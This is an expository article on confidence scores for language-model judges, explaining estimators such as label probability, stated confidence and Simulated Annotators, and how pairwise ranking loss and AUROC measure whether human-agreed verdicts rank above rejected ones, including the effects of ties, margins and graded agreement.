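# Ranking loss and AUROC as measures of how well a confidence score predicts human agreement with a model's judgements

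## What is a confidence score for a model's judgement, and why does its order matter?

Developers of language models often need to know which of two answers people would prefer, and they have far more pairs to compare than they can pay people to read. They commonly use another language model instead, instructing it to compare the two answers and name the better one. A language model used this way is called a *model judge*, and its decision on one item is called a *verdict*.

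A model's verdicts often differ from what people would have chosen, so many evaluation systems attach a number to each verdict. This *confidence score* should be higher where people are more likely to agree with the verdict, and the procedure that produces it is a *confidence estimator*. Pairwise ranking loss and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) both measure whether the verdicts people agree with score higher than the ones they reject. Both ignore how much higher, because of how people use the scores.

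### From two answers to an agreement label

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) reprints some of the items given to its judges. One question translates several sentences into an invented language, including "the cat is white" as "aka blux fii", "the chicken is white" as "aka jorr fii" and "the cat likes milk" as "urf blux orto". It then asks for a translation of "the cat likes chicken". Answer A is "aka jorr fii", which the question has already given for "the chicken is white". Answer B is "blux jorr orto", with a word-by-word breakdown. GPT-4, acting as the judge, picked B, and so did every human annotator.

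The verdict and the human label are both B, so the *agreement label* is 1. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) denotes this label by a(x), which is 1 when the verdict on item x matches the human label and 0 otherwise. If several people have labelled an item, Jung and colleagues take the majority's choice as the human label.

Answer B is wrong. In the sample sentence the thing liked comes first, so the translation should be "jorr blux orto", but B means that the chicken likes the cat. The agreement label is still 1, because it records only whether the judge's choice matches people's. A confidence score for a judge therefore predicts human choices rather than correctness.

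### Getting a number out of a judge

The most direct estimator is the *label probability*. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) takes the model's raw scores for only "A" and "B" at the point where the verdict begins, and rescales them to sum to one. The larger of the two is the confidence, so it can't be below 0.5. For example, if B gets 0.88 and A gets 0.12, the verdict is B with confidence 0.88.

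This requires nothing beyond the judge call itself, but it has limitations. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the final probability depends on that one line of reasoning, and Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the distribution over verdicts then narrows. Some providers also hide the probabilities. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) note in *VERDI* that, as of March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models provided none and OpenAI's reasoning models provided none while reasoning was on. When they could get probabilities, from a judge that had to reply in a structured format, nearly all were above 0.999. Values this close together can still be ranked, since 0.9995 is below 0.9999, but their order depends on the fourth decimal place.

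One can also ask the model to state its confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had chatbots answer factual questions and give the probability that each answer was correct. In another version, the model picked a phrase from a list ranging from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and the researchers converted the phrase to a number. They tried two conversions, one based on a survey of 123 people about what such phrases mean and the other on how often answers with each phrase were correct on held-out questions. The choice of conversion can change the order of the answers. If answers marked "likely" are right more often than answers marked "almost certain", the second conversion ranks them higher and the survey does not. Asking a judge for its confidence takes one extra line in the prompt. Badshah and colleagues ask for a score between 0.0, a total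 guess, and 1.0, absolute certainty.

A third approach is to run the judge several times with some randomness in its output and use the share of runs that return the most common verdict as the confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses ten runs. When the judge reasons before deciding, each run follows its own line of reasoning, so the share averages over many of them. Besides costing more, this method gives coarse scores. With five runs and two possible verdicts, the majority share can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, so many verdicts tie.

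Jung and colleagues started from how human evaluation works. It normally uses several annotators and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Their estimator, *Simulated Annotators*, imitates such a panel. For each of N people, the researchers put K comparisons that the person has already labelled at the top of a prompt, and the prompt then asks the model to predict this annotator's next verdict. The confidence is the highest average probability:

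$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p\big(y \mid x;\ (x_{1,j},y_{1,j}),\ldots,(x_{K,j},y_{K,j})\big)$$

Here x is the new item, y runs over the possible verdicts, and $(x_{i,j}, y_{i,j})$ is the i-th labelled example from person j. K and N are usually five or less. Suppose five prompts give answer B probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35. The average is 0.72, so the verdict is B with confidence 0.72, although the prompt for one simulated annotator gave A the higher probability. When a dataset has only one label per item, Jung and colleagues use those labels instead and vary the example items from prompt to prompt.

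When Badshah and colleagues reimplemented the method for comparison, they counted votes, whereas the formula averages probabilities. The same five prompts would then score 0.8, and the score again has only three possible values. The two estimators share a name but can put the same items in different orders.

Their own estimator, *Bidirectional Preference Entropy*, deals with position bias, the tendency of some judges to favour an answer because of where it stands in the prompt. It runs the judge twice, once in each order. Let $p_{\text{fwd}}$ be the probability that the judge gives to answer A when A comes first and $p_{\text{rev}}$ the probability it gives to the same answer when A comes second. Then

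$$\bar p = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{\text{fwd}} + p_{\text{rev}}), \qquad s(x) = -\big[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\big]$$

The entropy s measures uncertainty and peaks at about 0.69 when $\bar p$ is 0.5. Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when A is listed first and 0.25 when it is listed second. The model looks fairly confident in each prompt, but it favors whichever answer came first. The average $\bar p$ is 0.60 and the entropy is 0.67, close to the maximum. If A had received 0.95 in both positions, the entropy would be 0.20.

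Badshah and colleagues use the larger of $\bar p$ and $1-\bar p$ as the confidence score. Entropy falls as this score rises, so ranking items from lowest to highest entropy gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest confidence. The order therefore depends only on the average, $\bar p$, which hides how far apart the judge's two probabilities are. A judge that gives 0.95 and 0.25 gets the same score as one that gives 0.60 both times, though the first is biased and the second is undecided.

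All the remaining estimators learn from agreement labels. Jin and colleagues extend Simulated Annotators by running the judge with every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples. For five annotators with five examples each, this takes 5 × 31 = 155 prompts per item. A small neural network turns the resulting probabilities into one score. It is trained on pairs of verdicts, one that humans agreed with and one they rejected, to score the first above the second by a margin.

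Radharapu and colleagues use a method that needs far less computation. They fit a linear probe, a simple regression on the judge's internal activations at the last token, to minimise the squared difference between the predicted probability and the agreement label. Qi and colleagues use only the judge's written reasoning. Their logistic regression combines features including the share of reasoning steps that agree with the verdict and the share of quoted evidence that appears in the source document.

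With more than two possible answers, the designer also has to decide what counts as a clear win. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the runner-up's score from the winner's. If the scores are probabilities and there are two answers, this margin is 2p − 1, where p is the winner's probability, so it orders items exactly as p does. With three answers, the two orderings can differ. An item with probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 ranks above one with 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27 by top probability, but below it by margin (0.02 against 0.17).

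### Keeping some verdicts and passing on the rest

The main use of all these scores is *selective evaluation*. The user sets a threshold λ, keeps each verdict whose confidence is at least λ, and passes the other items to a stronger judge or a person. *Coverage* is the share of items whose verdict the user keeps. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) developed this method for image classifiers, and Jung and colleagues applied it to judges. In their system, a cheap model judges each item first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the item goes to a stronger model. An item gets no verdict if no model's confidence reaches its threshold.

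Here are ten invented verdicts. Score P comes from some estimator, and score Q is P squared.

| Verdict | Score P | Score Q | Agreement label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0 |

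With no threshold, coverage is 100% and six of the ten verdicts match the human label. A threshold of 0.80 on score P keeps the first five verdicts, so coverage drops to 50%. Four of those five match, an agreement rate of 80%. A threshold of 0.60 keeps eight verdicts, and six of them match, a rate of 75%.

The same threshold of 0.80 on score Q keeps only three verdicts, but a threshold of 0.64, which is 0.80 squared, keeps exactly the five that P kept. In general, if g is any strictly increasing function, then c(x) ≥ λ exactly when g(c(x)) ≥ g(λ), so the two scores can select exactly the same sets of verdicts. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the usual way to reach a coverage of c, which is to set the threshold at the (1 − c)·100th percentile of the scores on a held-out set. Once the user fixes the coverage in this way, only the order of the scores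 determines which verdicts are kept. Geifman and El-Yaniv accordingly require only "coherent ranking rather than absolute probability values" of a confidence function.

Changing the order, however, can change the agreement rate even when the judge and its verdicts stay the same. At 50% coverage, the best possible order of these ten verdicts would keep five that humans agree with, for an agreement rate of 100%. The worst would keep all four that humans reject and one they agree with, for a rate of 20%.

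Tied scores limit the available levels of coverage, because a threshold keeps or drops all judgements with the same score together. A score that takes only three values therefore allows at most three levels of coverage above zero.

### Accuracy, ordering and calibration

A judge's accuracy is easy to confuse with the ordering its score produces. Accuracy is how often the judge's verdict matches the human label, and in the example it is 60% whichever score one uses. Ordering is how well the score ranks verdicts that humans agree with above those they reject, and P and Q do this equally well.

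A confidence score is calibrated if verdicts with a confidence of about 0.8 match people's about 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. Score P is overconfident throughout. Its average is 0.89 for the top five verdicts, which have an agreement rate of 80%, and 0.64 for the bottom five, which have a rate of 40%. Squaring P to get Q keeps the verdicts in the same order but lowers the two averages to 0.80 and 0.41, which is almost perfect calibration, although ten verdicts are far too few to establish calibration in practice.

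A score can just as easily be well calibrated but fail to order the verdicts. If all ten verdicts get a confidence of 0.60, the score matches the overall agreement rate exactly, but no threshold can separate the verdicts people agree with from the rest. Tian and colleagues make the same point with a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% confidence, which gives it a calibration error of zero. Accuracy doesn't determine calibration or order either. A judge that matches people 95% of the time may have a score that is no help in finding the other 5%. With a perfect order, a judge that matches people only 60% of the time would let a user keep sixty verdicts in every hundred without a single disagreement.

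Whether a user needs calibrated scores or only well-ordered ones depends on how they choose the threshold. Someone who wants 90% agreement and sets λ = 0.90 without testing it is relying on calibration. Someone who tests thresholds on labelled data, as the methods with statistical guarantees do, can use badly scaled scores as long as their order is good.

In practice the three are not quite independent, because some estimators change the verdict along with the score. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.70 when it comes first and 0.10 when it comes second. If only the first order is used, the verdict is A. Bidirectional Preference Entropy averages the two probabilities to 0.40, so the verdict becomes B. If the human label is B, the agreement label then changes from 0 to 1. Simulated Annotators can also change the verdict. Two estimators built on the same judge may therefore rank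 different sets of agreed and rejected verdicts.

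## How are ranking loss and AUROC calculated, and how are they related?

Pairwise ranking loss and AUROC are both calculated by counting pairs of verdicts. Each pair has one verdict that people agreed with (agreement label 1) and one that they rejected (label 0). The two verdicts usually concern different questions, so these pairs are not the same as the pairs of answers that the judge compared.

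A test set with $n_1$ agreed and $n_0$ rejected verdicts has $n_1 n_0$ such pairs. *Pairwise ranking loss* is the share of them in which the rejected verdict has the higher confidence:

$$L = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,a_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,a_j=0} \mathbf{1}[c_i < c_j]$$

Here $a_i$ is the agreement label of verdict i, $c_i$ is its confidence, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. *AUROC* is the share of pairs in which the agreed verdict has the higher confidence, plus half the share in which the two are tied:

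$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,a_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,a_j=0} \Big(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Big)$$

*Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (Lukasik, Menon and colleagues, 2025) defines AUROC the same way for any task that ranks positive examples above negative ones. For a judge, the positives are the verdicts humans agree with, so AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn agreed verdict has higher confidence than a randomly drawn rejected one, counting ties as half.

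Suppose a judge gives eight verdicts with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, and their agreement labels are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Pairing each of the five agreed verdicts with each of the three rejected ones makes 15 pairs. The rejected verdict at 0.85 outranks three agreed ones, at 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The one at 0.65 outranks only the agreed verdict at 0.60, and the one at 0.55 outranks none. Four pairs are in the wrong order, so the ranking loss is 4/15, or 0.267. The other 11 are in the right order, so AUROC is 11/15, or 0.733.

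A perfect order has a ranking loss of 0 and an AUROC of 1. Random scores without ties average 0.5 on both. An AUROC below 0.5 means the order is worse than chance, and reversing it would raise the AUROC above 0.5.

The mix of agreed and rejected verdicts doesn't in itself affect either measure. If each rejected verdict in the example appeared ten times, 40 of the 150 pairs would be in the wrong order, so both measures would stay the same, but the judge's agreement rate would fall from 63% to 14%. Lukasik and colleagues give this property as a reason people use AUROC when one label is much rarer than the other.

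### The curve and the ranks

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, 2005) traces the name to signal detection theory, where engineers first used such curves to analyse radar images. The curve plots two rates as a user lowers the confidence threshold. The horizontal axis shows the false positive rate, which is the share of rejected verdicts that the user would keep at each threshold. The vertical axis shows the true positive rate, which is the share of agreed verdicts that the user would keep.

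Each row below shows the two shares for the eight verdicts when the threshold equals that row's confidence. Ranks increase with confidence.

| Confidence | Agreement label | Rank | Share of rejected verdicts kept | Share of agreed verdicts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
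| 0.65 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The curve starts at the bottom left, where the user keeps nothing. Each agreed verdict moves it up by 1/5 and each rejected verdict moves it right by 1/3. Each step to the right adds a strip 1/3 wide to the area under the curve. The strip's height is the share of agreed verdicts with higher confidence than that rejected verdict. The three strips have heights of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, so the area is (0.4 + 0.8 + 1.0)/3 = 0.733, which is also the share of pairs that are in the right order.

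A single threshold gives one point on the ROC curve, and scores that rank the examples quite differently can share that point. Agarwal and colleagues construct two scores for the same eight examples, four positive and four negative. Both scores put all four positives and the same two negatives above a threshold of zero, so they make the same two errors there. The first score ranks those two negatives below two of the positives and above the other two, while the second ranks them above all four. The first therefore orders 12 of the 16 positive-negative pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75, and the second orders only 8 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.50.

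Ranks give the same number with less work. Number the verdicts from the lowest confidence up, as in the table, and consider the i-th agreed verdict from the bottom. If its rank is $r_i$, then $r_i - 1$ verdicts stand below it, of which $i - 1$ are agreed, so $r_i - i$ are rejected. Summing over all the agreed verdicts gives the number of pairs in the right order, which is the Mann-Whitney statistic U:

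$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n_1} r_i - \frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \frac{U}{n_1 n_0}$$

The agreed verdicts in the example have ranks 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, which add up to 26. Subtracting 15 leaves 11, and dividing that by the 15 pairs gives 0.733 again. This method sorts the scores once instead of comparing every pair, which matters for large test sets because 7,000 agreed and 3,000 rejected verdicts make 21 million pairs.

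We can count the misordered pairs in the same way. *A Univariate Bound of Area Under ROC* (2018) uses the fact that $n_0 + i - r_i$ rejected verdicts rank above the i-th agreed one. In the example, these counts are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to four misordered pairs.

Statisticians developed the rank test to check whether values in one group tend to be larger than those in another. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists how the test relates to the area under the ROC curve, which radiologists were using without a clear account of what it meant. They stressed that this relationship holds whatever the distribution of scores in the two groups. This is useful for model judges because their confidence scores seldom follow a bell curve.

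### Ties

Every pair is in the right order, in the wrong order or tied. If T is the share of tied pairs, the share in the right order is 1 − L − T. AUROC adds half of T to that, so

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - L - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

Without ties, AUROC is exactly 1 − L, where L is the ranking loss. A lower ranking loss and a higher AUROC on the same verdicts are then the same result, like a lower error rate and a higher accuracy, so reporting both adds no independent evidence.

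With ties, the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the judge in the example could answer only "high" or "low", and gave "high" to the first four verdicts and "low" to the last four. The "high" group then contains three agreed verdicts and one rejected verdict, and the "low" group contains two of each. Only two pairs are misordered, each made up of the rejected "high" verdict and one of the agreed "low" verdicts.

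| Score | Right order | Wrong order | Tied | Ranking loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight different values | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.733 |
| "High" or "low" | 6 | 2 | 7 | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Same value for all | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0.500 |

Rounding halved the ranking loss, although it only removed information. Of the seven pairs that became ties, two had been in the wrong order and five in the right one. The loss fell because the two errors disappeared, and losing the five correct pairs did not increase it. AUROC gained half a point for each pair that had been in the wrong order and lost half a point for each that had been in the right one, so it fell by 1.5/15, or 0.1. A score that is the same for every verdict has a perfect ranking loss of 0, even though it's useless for choosing which verdicts to keep.

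Half credit for ties has a practical justification. If a user wants to keep a fixed number of verdicts and the cutoff falls inside a tied group, the score gives no basis for choosing among the tied verdicts. Picking at random puts an agreed verdict ahead of a rejected one half the time. Agarwal and colleagues accordingly describe AUROC as the share of pairs in the right order when ties are broken at random.

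The ROC curve gives the same answer. The "high" group moves the curve up by 3/5 and right by 1/3 at once, along a straight line. If the agreed verdicts in each group came first, the curve would go up before going right, and the area under it would be 0.867. If they came last, the area would be 0.400. The straight lines give the average of these two areas, 0.633.

The difference can be large in real data. Hanley and McNeil report one reader's ratings of CT scans from 109 patients with neurological problems, of whom 51 had an abnormality and 58 did not. The reader used five categories, from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of the 2,958 pairs of one patient with an abnormality and one without, 2,487 are in the right order, 161 are in the wrong order and 310 are tied. The ranking loss L is 0.054, so 1 − L is 0.946, but the AUROC is 0.893.

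Hanley and McNeil also fitted a smooth curve to these ratings and got an area of 0.911. They regard the 0.893 as a slight underestimate of how well the reader can tell the scans apart, since someone limited to five or six categories can't report finer impressions. AUROC could underestimate a model that states its confidence in round numbers for the same reason. But a user who has only the round numbers can't use any finer order behind them, so the AUROC of the scores as given is the relevant one for choosing which verdicts to keep.

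Ties are most likely to cause trouble with stated confidence. A judge that answers to one decimal place and never goes below 0.5 has six values available and may not use them all. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, which compares ways of getting confidence from models that grade answers, found that every method produced scores strongly skewed towards the top of the scale. If many verdicts share a few high values, many pairs will be tied.

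The share of tied pairs is the sum, over all confidence values, of the share of agreed verdicts at each value times the share of rejected verdicts at that value. For example, a judge might state only 0.95, 0.90 or 0.80, with these values given to 50%, 30% and 20% of agreed verdicts and 40%, 30% and 30% of rejected verdicts, respectively. The share of ties is then 0.20 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.35. The ranking loss is 0.26 and AUROC is 0.565, barely above chance. A finer score with no ties, a ranking loss of 0.40 and an AUROC of 0.60 would order the verdicts better, but would look much worse if the two were compared by ranking loss.

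Voting over a few runs also produces many ties, and so can rounding a fine-grained score too coarsely. For example, nearly all the probabilities from Qi and colleagues' judge would become 1.00 if saved to two decimal places.

The simplest fix is to count each tie as half an error. The ranking loss then becomes L + T/2, which always equals 1 − AUROC. In the table above, the "high" or "low" score would get 0.367 and the constant score 0.5. Reporting the share of ties alongside the strict loss also works, because readers can then calculate AUROC. Someone who needs a strict order, for instance to keep exactly half the verdicts, can break ties at random. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give ties half credit when they calculate AUROC for models that answer factual questions. When the cutoff falls among answers with equal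 confidence, they draw at random from those answers.

Researchers don't always make this distinction. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) defines a misranking risk that counts only pairs in strictly the wrong order, and equates its value on a sample with one minus the area under the curve. The two are equal only if no positive example ties with a negative one. Agarwal and colleagues note that Cortes and Mohri's earlier formula for AUROC didn't account for ties either.

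### Requiring a margin

Jin and colleagues use the strict ranking loss, but they treat it as a special case of a more demanding one. Their loss for an agreed verdict i and a rejected verdict j is

$$\ell_\gamma = \mathbf{1}[c_i < c_j + \gamma], \qquad \gamma \ge 0$$

The loss for a pair is now 0 if the agreed verdict beats the rejected one by at least the margin γ, and 1 otherwise. In the paper's explanation of this formula, "and otherwise 0" should read "and otherwise 1", as the formula itself shows.

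With γ = 0.10, the eight verdicts have seven errors instead of four, so the loss is 0.467. The three new errors are pairs in the right order but only 0.05 apart: 0.90 and 0.85, 0.70 and 0.65, and 0.60 and 0.55. The agreed verdict at 0.95 and the rejected one at 0.85 still don't count as an error, because a gap equal to the margin is enough.

With no margin (γ = 0), a tie adds nothing to the ranking loss, but with any γ above 0 it adds as much as a pair in the wrong order. For the "high" or "low" score, a tiny margin raises the loss from 2/15 to 9/15. Counting each tie as half a wrongly ordered pair, as AUROC does, gives 5.5/15, midway between these. AUROC is therefore 1 minus the average of the loss with no margin and the loss with a tiny one.

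A margin also makes the loss depend on the scale of the scores. Halving all eight confidences doesn't change their order, the ranking loss or AUROC, but it halves every gap, so the margin loss at γ = 0.10 rises from 7/15 to 10/15. Margin losses are therefore unsuitable for comparing estimators whose scores spread over different ranges. Jin and colleagues use the margin for training and for their theory, but evaluate the estimators with the ordinary loss.

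Training needs one more change. A small adjustment to a neural network usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the loss stays flat and gives the training algorithm no direction. Jin and colleagues replace it with a smooth function of the gap:

$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{-(c_i - c_j - \gamma)/0.1}\right)$$

With γ = 0, the training loss is 0.31 if the agreed verdict is ahead by 0.1, 0.69 if the two are tied, and 1.31 if the agreed verdict is behind by 0.1. Because ties add to this loss, a network can't reduce it to zero by giving every verdict the same confidence, although doing so would make the strict ranking loss zero.

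### Checking a published table

Readers can use the identity to check published results. If both numbers come from the same pairs, the strict ranking loss and AUROC should add up to 1 − T/2, which is 1 without ties and less than 1 with them. If the loss counts each tie as half an error, the sum should be exactly 1. The sum can't exceed 1 under either definition.

Jin and colleagues' main table gives ranking loss and AUROC for three judges on four datasets, with five or six confidence estimators each. The 64 sums of the two measures range from 0.977 to 1.015. The lowest is for the margin-trained estimator with the judge Qwen2.5-72B on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with competing responses (0.2707 + 0.7064). The highest is for Simulated Annotators with the same judge on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness (0.3678 + 0.6473). Rounding to four decimal places can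 add at most 0.0001 to a sum, yet 29 of the 64 exceed 1 by more than that. A second table, for two more judges, has the same problem, with sums from 0.986 to 1.011.

Ties could explain the sums below 1. A sum of 0.977, for example, would mean that 4.6% of pairs were tied. Ties can't explain the sums above 1, so the two columns must use different pairs or different definitions.

The AUROC column is probably the ordinary measure, because ranking loss and AUROC add up to very nearly 1, but the paper describes it loosely. Jin and colleagues write that AUROC measures discriminative power "with respect to human-agreement rate above the confidence threshold". This wording suggests a comparison between thresholds, which is a different kind of ranking loss, whereas an ordinary AUROC uses one agreement label per verdict and no agreement rates. The README of Alexkael's *MACR*, the paper's code repository,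 is a single line and defines neither column, so the question has to be settled from the evaluation code.

It seems likelier that the loss and AUROC were calculated from different pairs. Jin and colleagues train on 5,000 randomly constructed pairs. If they also estimated the test loss from 5,000 random pairs but calculated AUROC from all of them, chance alone would move the sums away from 1 by about 0.005 on average, which matches the actual average of 0.005. However, random pairs should affect every estimator about equally, and the average gaps are far from equal. They are 0.0015 for label probability, about 0.004 for the two methods that put annotators' examples in the prompt, 0.005 for a network trained without a margin and 0.010 for the network trained with a margin.

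Label probability has the least randomness of the methods because it involves no choice of examples and no training. The pattern would therefore be consistent with the two columns coming from separate runs, but separate runs wouldn't explain why the margin doubles the gap between the two trained networks.

The eight sums for stated confidence in the two tables are odd in another way, because they are all between 0.992 and 1.007. If the judges had stated only a few different values and the loss had followed the printed formula, the sums should be well below 1, like the 0.825 for the invented judge with three values. Either these judges stated their confidence in unusually fine steps, or the calculation didn't treat ties as the formula does.

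These discrepancies are small, but some of the differences between estimators are smaller. With Mistral-7B as the judge on TL;DR, a set of summaries, Simulated Annotators has a better ranking loss than a method that uses one randomly chosen annotator (0.4029 against 0.4085, where lower is better) but a worse AUROC (0.5987 against 0.6010). This could not happen if both measures were calculated on the same pairs and there were no ties. A lead of less than about 0.02 on either measure is too small to trust without knowing how Jin and colleagues calculated it. When an estimator leads by more than that on both measures, as the margin-trained one often does, the second lead adds almost no evidence that the estimator is better, because both measures are calculated from nearly the same count of pairs.

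## What counts as human agreement, and how does the choice change the score?

Ranking loss and AUROC treat all verdicts with an agreement label of 1 as equally successful, regardless of how many annotators agreed. Jung and colleagues show two such verdicts from Mistral-7B. In one, the model chose between two summaries of a post by someone who wanted a credit card, and 60% of the human annotators agreed with its choice. In the other, it compared two answers to "Who is Nicola Tesla?", and every annotator agreed.

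### One person, a majority or a share

The simplest target is one person's label. Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, has only one label per item, so its agreement label records whether that person agreed with the judge. TL;DR has several labels per item, so its agreement label records whether most of the labellers agreed with the judge. A third possible target is the *agreement rate*, the share of an item's labellers who agree with the judge's verdict.

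Suppose 70% of people would agree with a verdict. One randomly chosen person agrees with probability 0.70, but the majority of a randomly chosen panel of five agrees with probability 0.84. The share of the panel that agrees averages 0.70, though it can range from 0 to 1 in any one panel. A confidence of 0.70 is therefore well calibrated if it predicts one person's agreement, but too low if it predicts the majority's.

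The agreement rate is the share of people who agree with the model's verdict, not how much they agree with each other. If all five people reject a verdict, the agreement rate is 0, even though they agree with each other perfectly.

Datasets also differ in whether annotators may call two answers equally good. Jung and colleagues calculated AUROC only on items without ties. On Auto-J, a benchmark that allows a "tie" label, GPT-4 matched the human label on 63.2% of items, compared with 77.8% on Chatbot Arena. They suggest that the tie label may be why agreement was lower on Auto-J.

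### Comparing verdicts by degree of agreement

The standard forms of ranking loss and AUROC need a yes-or-no label, so a user with a panel of annotators has to set a threshold on the agreement rate, usually one half. The alternative is to keep the rates and compare every pair of verdicts whose rates differ. Here are six invented verdicts, each with five annotators and two confidence scores.

| Verdict | People who agree | Majority label | Score R | Score S |
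|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Both scores rank all four agreed verdicts above both rejected ones, so each has an AUROC of 1. But R gives higher confidence to the verdict that only three people accepted than to the one that all five accepted.

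Six verdicts make 15 pairs. Verdicts 2 and 3 have the same agreement rate, which leaves 14 pairs to order. Score S orders all 14 correctly. Score R orders 8 correctly and 3 incorrectly, and ties the other 3. Several statistics combine these counts into one number. Let C be the number of pairs in the right order, D the number in the wrong order and T the number tied only on the score.

| Measure | Formula | Score R | Score S |
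|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance index | (C + T/2) / (C + D + T) | 0.679 | 1 |
| Somers' D | (C − D) / (C + D + T) | 0.357 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau-a | (C − D) / all pairs | 0.333 | 0.933 |
| Kendall's tau-b | (C − D) / √(pairs with different rates × pairs with different scores) | 0.386 | 0.966 |

The concordance index directly extends AUROC to labels with more than two values, and equals AUROC when there are only two. Somers' D is always twice the concordance index minus 1. Both versions of Kendall's tau penalise score S for ordering verdicts 2 and 3, which have the same agreement rate. A panel of five allows only six agreement rates, so many pairs in a large test set will be tied in this way. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Beyond correlation* that statisticians dispute how well Kendall's tau handles a large share of ties. The concordance index avoids the problem by leaving out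 pairs with tied agreement rates.

Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, define ranking risk for graded labels similarly. An error is a pair in which the item with the smaller label ranks higher, so a pair with equal labels is never an error. The definition uses only the order of the labels, so ranking an item with an agreement rate of 0.6 above one with a rate of 0.8 counts the same as ranking an item with a rate of 0 above one with a rate of 1.

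Splitting the agreement rates at a threshold hides all of R's errors because they lie on one side of it. Moving the threshold reveals some of them. If a verdict needs four votes to count as agreed, verdict 4 becomes rejected and R's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.722, while S's stays at 1.

With two labels, the best possible score orders items by their chance of a positive label. *Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (2018) notes that a best score doesn't always exist for graded targets with more than two levels. It does exist if every panel has the same size and people vote independently with a fixed chance of agreeing with each verdict, because a verdict with a higher chance of agreement is then more likely to get the higher agreement rate in any comparison.

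### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Even a perfect confidence score usually can't reach an AUROC of 1 if people disagree. If the human label has a 90% chance of matching a given verdict, it will still differ one time in ten, and no score can predict when from the item alone.

The best AUROC a score can reach depends on how well it can order two verdicts drawn at random. Let p and p′ be the chances that people agree with the first and second verdicts. People agree with only the first with probability p(1 − p′), and with only the second with probability p′(1 − p). The first probability is larger exactly when p > p′, so the best score gives higher confidence to the verdict with the higher chance of agreement. The probability that people agree with only one verdict and the score ranks that verdict higher is then the larger of the two products.

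The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Here the gap is |p − p′|. The sum averages 2m(1 − m), because p and p′ are independent, and this is also the probability that the two labels differ. Dividing gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{m(1-m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|p-p'|}{2m(1-m)} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}|p-p'|}{4m(1-m)}$$

Clémençon and colleagues gave an equivalent formula for the lowest possible ranking risk, and Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) fully proved the result for AUROC in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*. The average gap E|p − p′| is called Gini's mean difference. Clémençon and colleagues give its largest value as ½m(1 − m), but it should be 2m(1 − m). The gap reaches this value, and the ceiling reaches 1, only when every p is 0 or 1.

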